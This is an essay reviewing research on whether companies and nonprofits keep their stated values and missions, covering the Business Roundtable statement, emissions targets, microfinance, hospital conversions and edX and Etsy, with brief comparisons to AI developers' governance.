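For *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2013), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales read the website of every company in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest listed US companies, between June and October 2011. They sorted the values they found into nine groups, counting both "honesty" and "accountability", for example, as integrity. They found that 85% of the companies advertised some values. Innovation appeared on 80% of the websites, and integrity and respect on 70%.

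They then compared these values with profit as a share of sales, the number of class-action lawsuits, customer satisfaction, and Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Companies that advertised integrity had more satisfied customers but did no better on the other three measures. In the final version, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2015, Guiso and colleagues conclude that "proclaimed values appear irrelevant".

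An early draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), contains a more direct test. Guiso and colleagues matched 197 of the S&P 500 companies with surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, a consultancy that asks employees 58 questions about their employer. They found no correlation between whether a company advertised a value on its website and how highly its own staff scored it on that value. Managers' answers matched the websites no better than other employees' answers did. This suggests the mismatch didn't arise because executives held the advertised values but failed to pass them down to junior employees.

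Guiso and colleagues do not think their data were too noisy to reveal a connection, because companies that spent more on research were more likely to advertise innovation, and because the survey scores were correlated with companies' performance. A more serious weakness is that companies apply to take part in the surveys, hoping for a place on the institute's list of the best employers. If most applicants treat their staff well, their scores will vary little, making it hard to detect any connection with the values advertised on their websites.

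Sull and colleagues avoided this problem by using Glassdoor, a website where employees can review their employers anonymously and without their consent. They compared more than 1.2 million reviews with the official values of 444 large organisations. They gave each value more weight if a company listed few others. Innovation got a weight of 25% at Charles Schwab, which lists four values, and 5% at Quicken Loans, which lists 19. To measure conduct, they calculated what share of the reviews mentioning a value did so in positive terms. They then ranked companies within their industries on both measures.

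The correlation between a company's official emphasis on a value and its employees' verdict was very weak for all nine values tested, and negative for collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity. Sull and colleagues describe this as no correlation, which is slightly stronger than their own notes support, since the results for agility, innovation and respect, though not integrity, were statistically significant. But with 444 companies, a correlation of about 0.12 is enough to pass even a strict significance test, and it would account for only about 1.5% of the differences between companies.

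People who post reviews are not a random sample of employees. Employees' expectations may also distort both the reviews and the Great Place to Work surveys. If a company talks constantly about teamwork, its staff may expect more of it and mark the company down for behaviour that employees elsewhere would praise. The company could then be better than its rivals and still get the same score. This might hide a modest connection between words and conduct, but it would be unlikely to hide a strong one for nine values at once.

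### Ethics language in company reports

In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Loughran, McDonald and Yun (2009) searched for ethics-related terms in the annual reports (10-Ks) that listed US companies filed with the securities regulator from 1994 to 2006. Companies that used such terms were more likely to be "sin" stocks (in businesses such as tobacco or gambling), to face class-action lawsuits and to score poorly on corporate governance. Loughran and colleagues suggest that managers who portray their company as ethical in these reports are more likely to be systematically misleading the public.

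That inference goes beyond what the correlation shows. A tobacco company, or one facing a shareholder lawsuit, has an obvious reason to discuss ethics in a legal document and can do so without deceiving anyone. Guiso and colleagues, by contrast, found no connection between advertised values and class actions. Different audiences may explain the discrepancy, since companies write their websites largely for customers and recruits, and their annual reports for investors and regulators. Either way, ethical language in an annual report is no reason to expect better conduct.

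Loughran and McDonald later studied the ethics codes of 350 S&P 500 companies with James Otteson. Mendoza College of Business, where they teach, describes the trend they found as increasingly moral, "or at least moralized", corporate governance. This time, companies whose codes used more moral words were more likely to appear on the Ethisphere Institute's list of the most ethical companies. But Ethisphere relies partly on information that the companies supply, so the result is partly a comparison of what companies say in two places.

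### The Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, gave researchers an unusually good way to test whether companies do what they say. Since 1997 the association had held that corporations exist principally to serve their shareholders. Now 181 chief executives signed a *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation*, committing themselves to deliver value to all their stakeholders, meaning customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. They all signed the same text, so differences in wording could not explain differences in conduct. Researchers could also compare the signatories with companies that had not signed, before and after the statement.

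Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, asked the press offices of 173 signatories who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer, 47 said the chief executive had approved it and the board had not. Boards usually vote on major changes of strategy, so Bebchuk and Tallarita infer that the chief executives did not expect the statement to bring any. Nearly three-quarters of the companies gave no clear answer, which weakens the finding. The missing answers probably don't make board approval look rarer than it was, though, because a company whose board had approved the statement would have had good reason to say so.

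Randi Val Morrison's *BRT Statement of Corporate Purpose* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) challenged the inference, noting that it rests on a theory about what chief executives would have done if they had taken the statement seriously. A chief executive who believed that the company already treated its stakeholders well would have had nothing new to put to the board. Two of the companies that answered the survey gave roughly this explanation. Their explanation supports Bebchuk and Tallarita's view that the signatories expected no change, but it doesn't show that they were insincere, because a company that was already committed wouldn't need to change either.

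In a second study, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita examined more than 600 documents from 128 listed US signatories over the following two years. They looked first at governance guidelines, in which boards set out the principles they work by. Of the 105 companies that updated their guidelines, nine changed the language about the company's purpose, and 57 kept language that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the first anniversary of the statement and kept a sentence about serving shareholders' long-term interests. JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive chaired the Business Roundtable when it issued the statement, still described its board as overseeing management "on behalf of the Firm's shareholders".

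Shareholders of 26 signatories submitted more than 40 proposals about putting the statement into practice. The companies opposed every one, and none accepted that signing required it to change anything. Bebchuk and Tallarita also found no company that tied its directors' pay to the welfare of any group other than shareholders.

A Business Roundtable spokeswoman told Fortune (2021) that the research was "deeply flawed", and that the statement fitted existing corporate law and did not require companies to change their bylaws or governance guidelines. The Roundtable argues that businesses can't reward shareholders in the long run without investing in everyone else who makes them successful. Its president, Joshua Bolten, had written on the statement's first anniversary that companies had "held to their commitments".

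The legal part of this defence has some merit. Almost 70% of the listed US signatories are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts expect directors of ordinary companies to serve shareholders, so their lawyers had good reason not to change the guidelines. A company can also raise wages or cut pollution without rewriting any document. This would be the reverse of decoupling, since practice would change while formal policy stayed the same. But the defence also makes the statement weaker as evidence, because if signing required no change to anything a board had written, an uncommitted company could sign almost as easily as a committed one.

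### Signatories against their peers

Documents are at best an indirect measure of how a company treats people. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, looked at conduct, using a database of penalties above $5,000 for breaking US federal laws. They had enough data on 141 of the original signatories. Because signatories are much larger than the average listed company, a simple comparison would mislead, so they gave each of 3,961 other companies a weight. The weights made the comparison group resemble the signatories in market value, profitability, growth and other financial characteristics. They then estimated, in simplified form:

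chance of a violation = baseline + β₁ × signatory + β₂ × signatory × after signing + adjustments for other differences

Here "signatory" is 1 for a company that signed and 0 for any other, and "after signing" is 1 in 2020 and 0 in 2018. β₁ should be negative if the signatories already behaved better than their peers, and β₂ should be negative if signing led them to improve.

Instead, β₁ was positive, meaning that signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their peers to have committed a violation in a given year. Across the whole weighted sample, 54.3% of company-years included a violation, so the gap implies rates of very roughly 65% for signatories and 44% for their peers. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. Raghunandan and Rajgopal chose these two areas because the chief executives had specifically mentioned employees and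 the environment. β₂ could not be distinguished from zero, so there was no sign that the signatories had improved relative to their peers.

Penalties depend on how often inspectors visit as well as how a company behaves, and a famous company with many sites may get more visits than its financial profile would suggest. That could explain part of the gap. It explains the lack of improvement less well, because inspectors presumably visited these companies as often before they signed as afterwards. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year to compare, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal got the same result when they compared 2017 and 2018 with 2020 and 2021. They caution that companies might still improve over a longer period. A test with only 141 signatories could also miss a small improvement.

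The 59 companies that added their names later had records no different from those of companies that never signed, although the group is too small for a strong test. The original signatories had worse records than the later ones. If signing were a credible signal, they should have been the more committed group, since they signed before anyone knew how the public would react. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that some may have signed to distract regulators from those records. They can't test this directly, but they found that signatories also spent more on lobbying and received more government subsidies than their peers.

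The main evidence in the statement's favour comes from Dammann and Lawrence's *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (2024). They argue that chief executives who signed without meaning it took a greater risk, because they are more likely to act against the statement later, and so to be publicly shamed and gain a reputation for dishonesty. They conclude that a signature is an informative, "if fuzzy", signal.

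They found that signatories had higher ESG scores, which are commercial ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance record. Their scores for treatment of employees and communities rose further in the following years. Signatories were also slightly more likely than other listed companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies gave the signatories higher ESG scores than their peers, but they argue that the scores mostly reflect how much a company chooses to disclose. They cite their own earlier finding that the scores are unrelated to legal violations or carbon emissions. If they are right, Dammann and Lawrence have largely shown that companies that sign public statements also publish a lot of other material about their good works.

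Research on diversity has had similar results. In "Diversity Washing" (2024), Andrew Baker and colleagues compared how much listed US companies discussed diversity in their disclosures with the gender and racial make-up of their workforces. They found significant discrepancies between companies' public positions and their hiring. Companies that talked about diversity far more than their workforces seemed to justify got better ESG scores and attracted more money from ESG-minded investors, even though they were more likely to incur penalties for discrimination. A sincere wish to change, as the theory of aspirational talk would suggest, could explain why a company with few women or minority employees talks about diversity, but not why it would be more likely to be penalized for discrimination.

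Leaving Russia is better evidence than an ESG score because it was a costly act that no chief executive could have had in mind in 2019. But Dammann and Lawrence describe the effect as slight, and the statement made no promise about it. The violations deserve more weight in predicting how signatories will treat workers and the environment. Someone who learned in 2019 that a company had signed should not have expected it to break fewer laws than its peers.

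Some corporate talk seems to predict conduct. According to Raghunandan and Rajgopal, a 2021 working paper by Chava, Du and Malakar found that companies whose managers discussed environmental topics on earnings calls, where managers present results to financial analysts, later released fewer toxic chemicals. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that these calls leave less room for greenwashing because managers are often answering analysts' questions. If so, outsiders may learn more from what executives say under questioning than from what they choose to publish.

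### Purpose, profit and fidelity

Other research seems more favorable to mission statements, though most of it measures financial success. In "Looking for the value of mission statements" (2011), a meta-analysis of 20 years of studies, Sebastian Desmidt, Anita Prinzie and Adelien Decramer found a small positive relationship between mission statements and financial performance.

"Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance" (2019), by Claudine Gartenberg, Andrea Prat and George Serafeim, measured purpose by employees' beliefs instead of official texts. It drew on about 500,000 responses to the Great Place to Work surveys, using agreement with statements such as "My work has special meaning" and "I feel good about the ways we contribute to the community". Companies performed better financially in later years if employees both felt a strong sense of purpose and thought that management was clear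 about where the company was going and how it would get there. Purpose alone did not predict financial performance. The link depended more on the beliefs of middle managers and professional staff than on those of senior executives or hourly workers.

Guiso and colleagues also found that employees' views predicted company performance better than company websites did. They measured integrity by how strongly employees agreed with two survey statements, that managers do what they say and that they run the business honestly and ethically. When employees' ratings of integrity were one standard deviation higher (a measure of the typical spread between companies), Tobin's q was 0.19 standard deviations higher and profitability was 0.09 standard deviations higher. Because contented employees may rate everything highly, Guiso and colleagues adjusted for answers that should have little to do with integrity,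 such as whether the workplace was physically safe, and the relationship remained.

None of this shows that companies with missions keep to them. If Fernway, the imaginary map company, pledged not to sell its users' travel records and then sold them, its profits would go up. A study that measured success by profit would count breaking the pledge as a better result than keeping it. The promise that matters most to outsiders is that a company will put the public first when that costs money, and high profits can't be evidence that it has done so.

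Profit may also lead to a sense of purpose, rather than result from it. A successful company has the time and money to write a mission statement, and its staff have more to be proud of. Gartenberg and colleagues reduced this problem by predicting later performance while adjusting for current performance. But that adjustment doesn't make employees' pride evidence of how a company treats people outside it, because employees of a company that harms the public may sincerely find their work meaningful.

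The survey statement about management's actions matching its words comes closest to measuring fidelity, although employees are probably judging promises made to them more than promises made to the public. Guiso and colleagues used it and the statement about honesty to study the effect of ownership. Companies listed on a stock exchange scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private companies, but listed companies that had received venture capital did not score lower. Among listed companies, those with a large shareholder scored lower. Guiso and colleagues suspect that a focus on shareholder value makes integrity harder to sustain. The study mostly compares different companies rather than the same companies before and after listing, so the companies that chose to list may already have been different. Still, the results give outsiders a reason to revisit their forecasts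 when a company goes public.

### How often companies meet dated targets

When a company sets a target with a deadline, researchers can judge it by the measure it chose for itself. "Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes" (Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets and 88 missed them. The other 320 companies (31%) stopped reporting on their targets and never disclosed the outcomes.

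The success rate therefore depends heavily on what an outsider assumes about the targets that disappeared.

| Assumption about the 320 targets that disappeared | Share of all targets met |
|---|---|
| Companies met all of them | 92% |
| Companies met them as often as the targets they reported on | 88% |
| Companies met half of them | 76% |
| Companies met none of them | 61% |

A company that has met its target has good reason to announce it, so most of the silent companies had probably fallen short. Some may have merged with other companies or replaced the target with a new one, so counting every target that disappeared as a failure would be harsh. A range of 61% to 76% seems reasonable. Anyone scoring AI companies' pledges must also decide how to count the ones that the companies have stopped mentioning.

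Even this range probably overstates how often companies in general keep their promises. These companies chose their own targets, and some may have picked numbers they expected to reach without trying. The pandemic also cut travel and production in 2020, which would have helped some of them meet their targets. And reducing emissions often means using less energy, which saves money. Companies would presumably keep fewer of the promises that get more expensive over time, such as a promise to hold back a profitable product.

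Jiang and colleagues also found no significant reaction in share prices, media sentiment, environmental scores or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders when companies missed their targets, although announcing the targets had improved the companies' media sentiment and environmental scores. Someone who relied on the news would therefore have underestimated how often emissions targets fail, whereas famous scandals encourage people to overestimate failure.

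Because missing a target has so few consequences for a company, setting one is a weak signal of commitment. Yet at least three in five companies met theirs, a far better record than the research on advertised values would suggest. Jiang and colleagues' results can't show how many of those companies would have cut their emissions just as much without a target.

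## How and how often nonprofits and hybrid organisations drift

Every company in those studies had owners who stood to gain if it broke its promises. A nonprofit has no such owners, because the law forbids it to pay any profit it earns to the people who control it. Economists have long thought that this makes a nonprofit's promises easier to believe.

In "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise" (1980), Henry Hansmann gave the standard explanation for why people trust nonprofits more. Someone who arrives at a hospital in an emergency can't shop around or check the treatment, so an owner could skimp on care and keep the savings. Hansmann called this contract failure, and argued that patients trust a nonprofit hospital more because nobody in charge can keep the savings. Earlier research, for example, had found that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, which are a cheap way to keep residents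 calm.

### Why giving up profit makes a promise believable

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this argument into a model in which even a selfish founder may prefer a nonprofit. The founder collects payment before choosing the quality of the service, and no court can verify that quality. Cutting quality saves money but hurts the founder's reputation or conscience. The founder of a for-profit company keeps every dollar saved, while the founder of a nonprofit can enjoy the money only as perks, such as a better office or shorter hours, which are worth less than cash.

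Suppose a founder minds losing a unit of quality as much as losing b dollars, and values a dollar of perquisites at d dollars, where d is less than 1. A for-profit founder keeps cutting quality as long as cutting another unit saves more than b dollars, but a nonprofit founder stops sooner, once cutting another unit would save less than b/d dollars.

In a hypothetical nursery, quality runs from 0 to 5. Care of quality q costs q²/2 thousand dollars per child, b is $2,000 and d is one half. Parents would pay $20,000 if they expected quality of 5, and $4,000 less for each point below that. They know how each kind of founder will behave, so they can predict the quality they will get.

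| Thousands of dollars per child | For-profit nursery | Nonprofit nursery |
|---|---|---|
| Quality the founder chooses (0 to 5) | 2 | 4 |
| Price parents will pay | 8 | 16 |
| Cost of care | 2 | 8 |
| Surplus | 6 | 8 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | 6 | 4 |
| Cost to the founder's reputation or conscience | 6 | 2 |
| Founder's net gain | 0 | 2 |

The founder does better with the nonprofit, even though half the value of the surplus is lost, because parents will pay twice as much. But if parents would pay $40,000 for perfect care, the founder would choose the for-profit nursery, which yields a net gain of $20,000, compared with $12,000 from the nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. The nonprofit form is therefore least attractive to founders when the most money is at stake. OpenAI was in roughly this position before it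 restructured.

The commitment also fails if the founder can collect the money as a nonprofit and then convert to a for-profit company. Glaeser and Shleifer thought US law restricted this well enough to make nonprofit status a "pretty credible commitment", though they acknowledged some abuses.

Contract failure can't be the whole explanation. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point out that nonprofit foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture company IKEA, whose customers can easily judge the quality of what they buy. They suggest that a purpose can serve some of the functions that shareholders serve elsewhere, by giving managers a direction, motivating staff and giving other people something to enforce. Their opening example is Anthropic, whose founders gave a trust with a public purpose a role in controlling the company. Hwang and Lund admit that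 such success is hard to quantify and that much of the evidence is anecdotal.

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (*American Business Law Journal*, 2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms, and objects to comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. That comparison could mislead because a nonprofit manager on a fixed salary gains little from cutting quality but may also lose little if the organisation's reputation suffers, since there is no owner whose investment would lose value.

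### Pressures that remain

Organisations without owners lack one motive for drift, but they can still drift for other reasons. Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, emphasises heavy dependence on one funder and conflicting demands from the different sectors an organisation works in. For instance, a charity that runs a café for unemployed teenagers has to satisfy customers who want fast service, a council that wants training certificates and social workers who want patience with the slowest trainee. Whoever controls the next year's budget is likely to get their way in most disputes.

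Funders can have this effect without giving orders. In *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014) describe research from the 1960s showing that programmes for the blind came to concentrate on blind adults who could work, because donors found them more appealing. They also cite a survey in which nearly a quarter of respondents admitted changing priorities or goals to get a particular contribution. That rate is much higher than the one Tremblay-Boire found among Canadian charities, but changing a priority for one gift is a smaller concession than taking on an activity that doesn't fit the mission.

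Commercial income can make an organisation less dependent on donors, but customers make demands too. In "The Governance of Social Enterprises" (2014), Alnoor Ebrahim, Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair distinguish organisations whose customers are the people they exist to help from organisations that sell to one group in order to help another. A lender to the poor is an example of the first type, and it can drift by choosing richer borrowers. A charity that runs second-hand shops to fund cancer research is an example of the second, and its managers may gradually give more attention to the shops than to the research. AI companies that pledge to benefit humanity face both risks, because their paying customers are among the people they promise to help but are only a small share of them.

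Hiring professional staff can also change a charity's mission. A charity that starts selling services needs accountants and marketing staff, who bring the standards of their professions. Maier, Meyer and Steinbereithner (2016), in *Nonprofit Organizations Becoming Business-Like*, note that professionals may have an interest in promoting standards that require more people like themselves. The mission can change this way without anyone wanting it to. Each new hire makes the next one look more reasonable, and after ten years the people who choose the charity's projects may have quite different backgrounds from its founders.

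Maier and colleagues reviewed 599 works on nonprofits that had become more like businesses. Researchers understood the causes fairly well, but the evidence on whether this change led service-providing nonprofits to drift from their missions was "inconclusive". Some studies found that commercial activities helped nonprofits achieve their missions, while others found that these nonprofits provided less to the poor. The disagreement may come partly from method, since researchers who looked for harm typically relied on interviews and case studies, while those who looked for benefits also used large samples.

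Newer surveys are more favourable to professional management. Meyer (2025), in *Breaking Good?*, summarises four of them. In a survey of 521 Swiss nonprofits, strategic management was associated with less mission drift, and coercive pressure from outside with more. Among nonprofits in Flanders, the share of income from sales had no clear relationship with how much service, advocacy or community building they did. Meyer suggests that planning forces an organisation to state its mission clearly, which it must do before it can be faithful to it.

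These surveys rely heavily on what nonprofits' leaders report about their own organisations, and a director who has just finished a strategic plan may be especially unlikely to notice or admit drift. The Swiss sample was also a convenience sample, so we can't use it to estimate how common drift is. Even so, the surveys make it hard to argue that commercial income by itself usually ruins a nonprofit.

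### Where new mission statements come from

Koch and colleagues tested some of these explanations on mission statements. In 1980 and 1981 they interviewed the heads of 229 charities in Minneapolis and St Paul, then returned three times over the next 15 years. For the 155 charities with usable data at the end, they recorded which of nine activities and 13 groups of beneficiaries each mission statement mentioned. They also asked each charity which others in the sample it exchanged information, staff or clients with, and at which ones its managers knew someone personally.

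The mission statements described the charities' work quite accurately. Across two of the rounds, the correlation between mentioning an activity and reporting it as actual work was about 0.8 for culture and recreation, and 0.33 for education. Sull and colleagues found far weaker correlations between companies' official values and employees' assessments. The managers described both the mission and the work, which probably inflates the charities' correlations, though the interviewers asked about the work first. The gap may also arise because it is easier to tell whether a charity provides recreation than whether a company has integrity.

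Koch and colleagues then used each charity's situation in one round to predict its mission statement four years later. In simplified form, the model was

log-odds that the mission mentions an activity = baseline + 5.07 × already mentions it + 2.57 × share of partners that mention it + adjustments for funding, size and age

where partners with closer ties count for more. For a charity of average size and funding, these estimates imply that an activity missing from the mission has a chance of under 2% of appearing four years later if no partner mentions it, and of 5% or 6% if half of them do. An activity already in the mission has a chance of about 70% of still being there if no partner mentions it, and about 90% if half do. Missions are therefore sticky, and partners matter both for what charities add and for what they drop.

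Money mattered much less. Neither reliance on donations nor the share of income from government predicted changes in the text when Koch and colleagues pooled all the activities or all the beneficiaries. "Mission did not follow money," they conclude. They also found no sign that uncertainty about funding led charities to copy their partners.

Charities that were about to change in the same direction may already have sought one another out. The sample also includes only survivors. About a third of the charities first interviewed had dropped out by 1996, and if those that abandoned their missions were more likely to close, missions would look more durable than they are. A funder's influence could also have appeared and faded within the four-year gap.

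The result is compatible with the Swiss finding on outside pressure, because a funder can change what a charity does without changing its mission statement. *Taking Nonprofits at Their Word* (Berlan, 2013) opens with a nonprofit that kept the wording of its mission but came to interpret it differently. Within a year of creating a new post to head its programmes, it had moved from scattered one-off projects to a long-term presence in particular communities.

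Berlan followed 152 internationally active nonprofits over 14 years and studied four in depth. He found little support for the idea that organisations change mainly in response to outside pressure. In the case studies, groups of insiders who interpreted the mission differently competed for control, and the winners changed the strategy. Four cases are too few to say how often this happens, but if the pattern holds for AI companies, a change in who runs the research or product teams could be a better warning of drift than a change to the website.

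### Microfinance

Researchers have measured drift most thoroughly in microfinance, because lenders record the size of every loan. A small loan costs about as much to administer as a large one. If that cost is $40 a year, a lender has to charge 40% interest to cover it on a $100 loan, but only 4% on a $1,000 loan. A lender that needs to make money therefore has a reason to drop its poorest clients and lend larger sums to people who are better off.

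Compartamos divided the microfinance field. It began in Mexico in 1990 as a nonprofit, turned itself into a finance company in 2000 and became a bank in 2006. In April 2007 its existing shareholders, who had originally invested about $6 million, sold about 30% of the shares to the public for roughly $450 million. Borrowers were paying around 100% a year in interest and tax, and the profits from those loans made the shares so valuable. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and shared the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize with it, said he was shocked. In a 2011 *New York Times* article, he described the turn to commercial microfinance as mission drift.

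Defenders of the sale could point out that Compartamos had grown about tenfold since 2000, to more than 600,000 borrowers, nearly all of them women with small loans. Nonprofits and a public development institution owned much of the bank, so a large part of the gain went to organisations with public purposes. Whether Compartamos drifted depends on whether its mission was to reach as many poor women as possible, which it did very well, or to lend to them on generous terms.

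"Microfinance Mission Drift?" (2010), by Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm, looked for drift across several hundred rated microfinance lenders in many countries over 11 years. Their main measure was average loan size. They also checked whether lenders had moved towards urban customers, towards men, or away from group lending, a common way to reach people without collateral. They found that average loans had not grown in the industry as a whole, and that lenders had not shifted towards individual loans or urban customers.

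They did find the pressure that Yunus feared. Lenders with higher average profits tended to make larger loans, but so did lenders with higher costs. A lender that pursued profit by becoming more efficient could therefore offset the tendency to drift, because cheaper administration makes small loans worthwhile again. This suggests that an outsider should ask how an organisation makes its money as well as how much it makes.

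Loan size is an imperfect measure of drift, however. Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz, in "On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions" (2011), note that lenders often start clients with small loans and offer larger ones as they repay. They may also make some large loans to richer clients to subsidise small ones. Both practices raise the average loan size even though the lender still serves the poor. The measure can also miss real complaints, such as those against Compartamos, whose critics objected to its prices and to who collected the profits.

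Later work has not settled the matter. Patrick Reichert's "A Meta-Analysis Examining the Nature of Trade-Offs in Microfinance" (2018) combined results from dozens of studies and found that whether financial performance conflicts with social performance depends on how researchers measure each. Drift at an AI company is likely to be even harder to measure, because there is no indicator as simple as loan size.

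### When nonprofits become companies

Conversions come closest to a natural experiment on the nonprofit form, because the same organisation operates first without owners and then with them, but they are uncommon. Cutler and Jill Horwitz counted 330 conversions among about 5,000 US nonprofit hospitals between 1970 and 1995, or roughly one hospital in 380 each year. A later study of 5,064 hospitals found 509 between 1991 and 2019, or roughly one in 280 each year. At those rates, someone who knew nothing else about a nonprofit hospital should have expected it to remain nonprofit for decades.

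In 2014 Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha published a comparison of 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that didn't. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. Healio's *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes* (2014) reports that patients fared no differently. Death rates did not rise relative to the comparison group, and the converting hospitals did not treat a smaller share of poor or minority patients. Jha told the Harvard Gazette that a focus on for-profit or nonprofit status "is a distraction" for anyone who wants better hospital care.

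Older studies were less reassuring. Data from the 1990s generally linked hospitals' conversions to for-profit status to higher margins but also to higher mortality, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*

*Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2023), the study that counted 509 conversions, challenges the reassuring view. Hospitals usually convert after years of poor results, often as a last resort before closing. Comparing the same hospital before and after conversion therefore can't separate the effect of the profit motive from the effects of new money and earlier decline. Care may hold steady because new money hides the harm done by the profit motive, or get worse because the hospital was already declining.

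To solve this problem, the study used state laws on conversions. About half of US states have passed such laws, some of which require the attorney general's approval. The study scored each state from 0 to 3 by the number of hurdles, and used changes in the score to predict which hospitals would convert. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12% of hospitals convert where the law makes it easy and 7% where it makes it hard, and that emergency spending is $500 per bed lower where it is easy. If the laws affect spending only through conversions, the extra 5% of hospitals that converted must account for the whole difference, so they must have cut their spending by an average of $500 divided by 0.05, or $10,000 per bed.

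Using this method, the study found that conversion led hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms, treat fewer patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and provide less social work. Converted hospitals charged more for drugs and supplies and performed more profitable surgery. Patients became less satisfied, and emergency rooms at nearby nonprofit hospitals got busier. The new owners tended to replace doctors on the board with people who had business degrees.

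The invented figures also show the method's weakness. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies everything by 20, including any small difference between states that is unrelated to conversions. One of the three hurdles, a "certificate of need", also lets a state review major investments in health care, so it might affect hospitals that never consider converting. The study checked for several such problems and found that the laws did not change the average level of competition or the rate of unrelated mergers. But an attorney general could still approve a conversion on condition that the emergency room stays open, and the law would then affect care directly.

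The two studies disagree about poor patients, but much of the rest can be reconciled. A hospital can treat heart attacks as well as ever while closing psychiatric beds and cutting social workers. Joynt and colleagues looked mostly at the care patients received once admitted. The later study also looked at services a hospital might stop offering, where drift away from the community would be likely to show. It also found that nonprofit hospitals have to provide many of those services to keep their tax exemption. If so, hospitals that seemed devoted to their mission were partly just complying with the tax code.

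When a nursing home's quality changes after a conversion, the conversion may not be the cause. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* cites research from the US and Sweden in which homes that converted to for-profit ownership declined on some measures of quality. Homes that converted from for-profit ownership generally improved afterwards, but they had also been improving beforehand, which their new legal form can't have caused.

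Some nonprofit health insurers also became for-profit companies. Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans began as nonprofits that were expected to cover people whom other insurers refused, in return for tax exemptions. In *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, Dafny (2019) studied conversions in 11 states. Where the converting plan had a large share of the market, both it and its rivals raised premiums. An earlier version of the study, written with Subramaniam Ramanarayanan, found no significant effect on average premiums across all the markets. Dafny concludes that for-profit insurers are more likely than nonprofits to use their market power.

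Lieber (2017), in *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?*, found that the share of people with insurance was 1.4 percentage points higher five years after a nonprofit insurer became a for-profit. But he also found signs that insurers had become more selective about risk, so the sick people whom the plans were originally meant to protect may have been worse off even though overall coverage rose.

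### From hospitals to AI developers

Hospitals that convert are usually short of money and have few other options. A leading AI developer would more likely convert because investors are offering it more money than a nonprofit can accept. It would then not get the relief from financial trouble that may have protected patients in Joynt and colleagues' sample, and it would face much greater pressure to earn a return on the new money.

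The harms of drift are also harder to count at AI developers than at hospitals. Thousands of hospitals do similar work, and public agencies record how many of their patients die, so researchers can notice within a few years if converted hospitals become more dangerous. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and the accidents that worry people most may not have happened before. Many of the people at risk would not be customers, so they couldn't switch to another company if standards dropped.

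Dafny's result seems to apply to AI companies better than the mortality figures do. It suggests that legal form matters most when customers have few alternatives, and that rivals may follow a converted market leader rather than restrain it. For a small AI company with many competitors, conversion might change little that outsiders could see.

### edX, Etsy and Wikipedia

Technology organisations have faced the same pressures. Harvard and MIT founded edX in 2012 as a nonprofit to offer university courses online. Its main rival, Coursera, was a company that could raise money from investors, and it listed its shares in March 2021. A few months later, Harvard and MIT agreed to sell edX to 2U, a listed education company, for $800 million. 2U promised to run edX as a public benefit company and to keep letting people take courses for free.

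The $800 million went to a nonprofit, now called Axim Collaborative, which works to widen access to education. The money therefore kept its charitable purpose, but the website and its users passed to 2U, a company with shareholders. People who gave time to edX because it was a nonprofit could reasonably call this drift. 2U filed for bankruptcy in July 2024 and handed control to its lenders, a change of ownership that a seller can't rule out by obtaining promises about the mission.

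Etsy, an online market for handmade goods, was always a for-profit company. In 2012 B Lab, a nonprofit, certified it as a B Corp, which meant that its social and environmental record met B Lab's standards. Etsy listed its shares in 2015. To keep the certification, it would have had to reincorporate as a public benefit corporation. In May 2017, under pressure from an activist investor, the board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff over the following weeks. That November Etsy said it would let the certification lapse.

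Etsy's mission changed too, from reimagining commerce "in ways that build a more fulfilling and lasting world" to "keep commerce human". The company also raised its commission on sales from 3.5% to 5% in 2018 and to 6.5% in 2022, when some sellers went on strike. Yet sales on Etsy grew enormously over those years, helped by the pandemic, and many sellers earned more. While Etsy held the certificate, it was fairly good evidence of the company's commitment, because keeping it took effort. Etsy then refused to change its legal duties, as keeping the certificate would have required, and outsiders learned more from that refusal than they had from the certificate.

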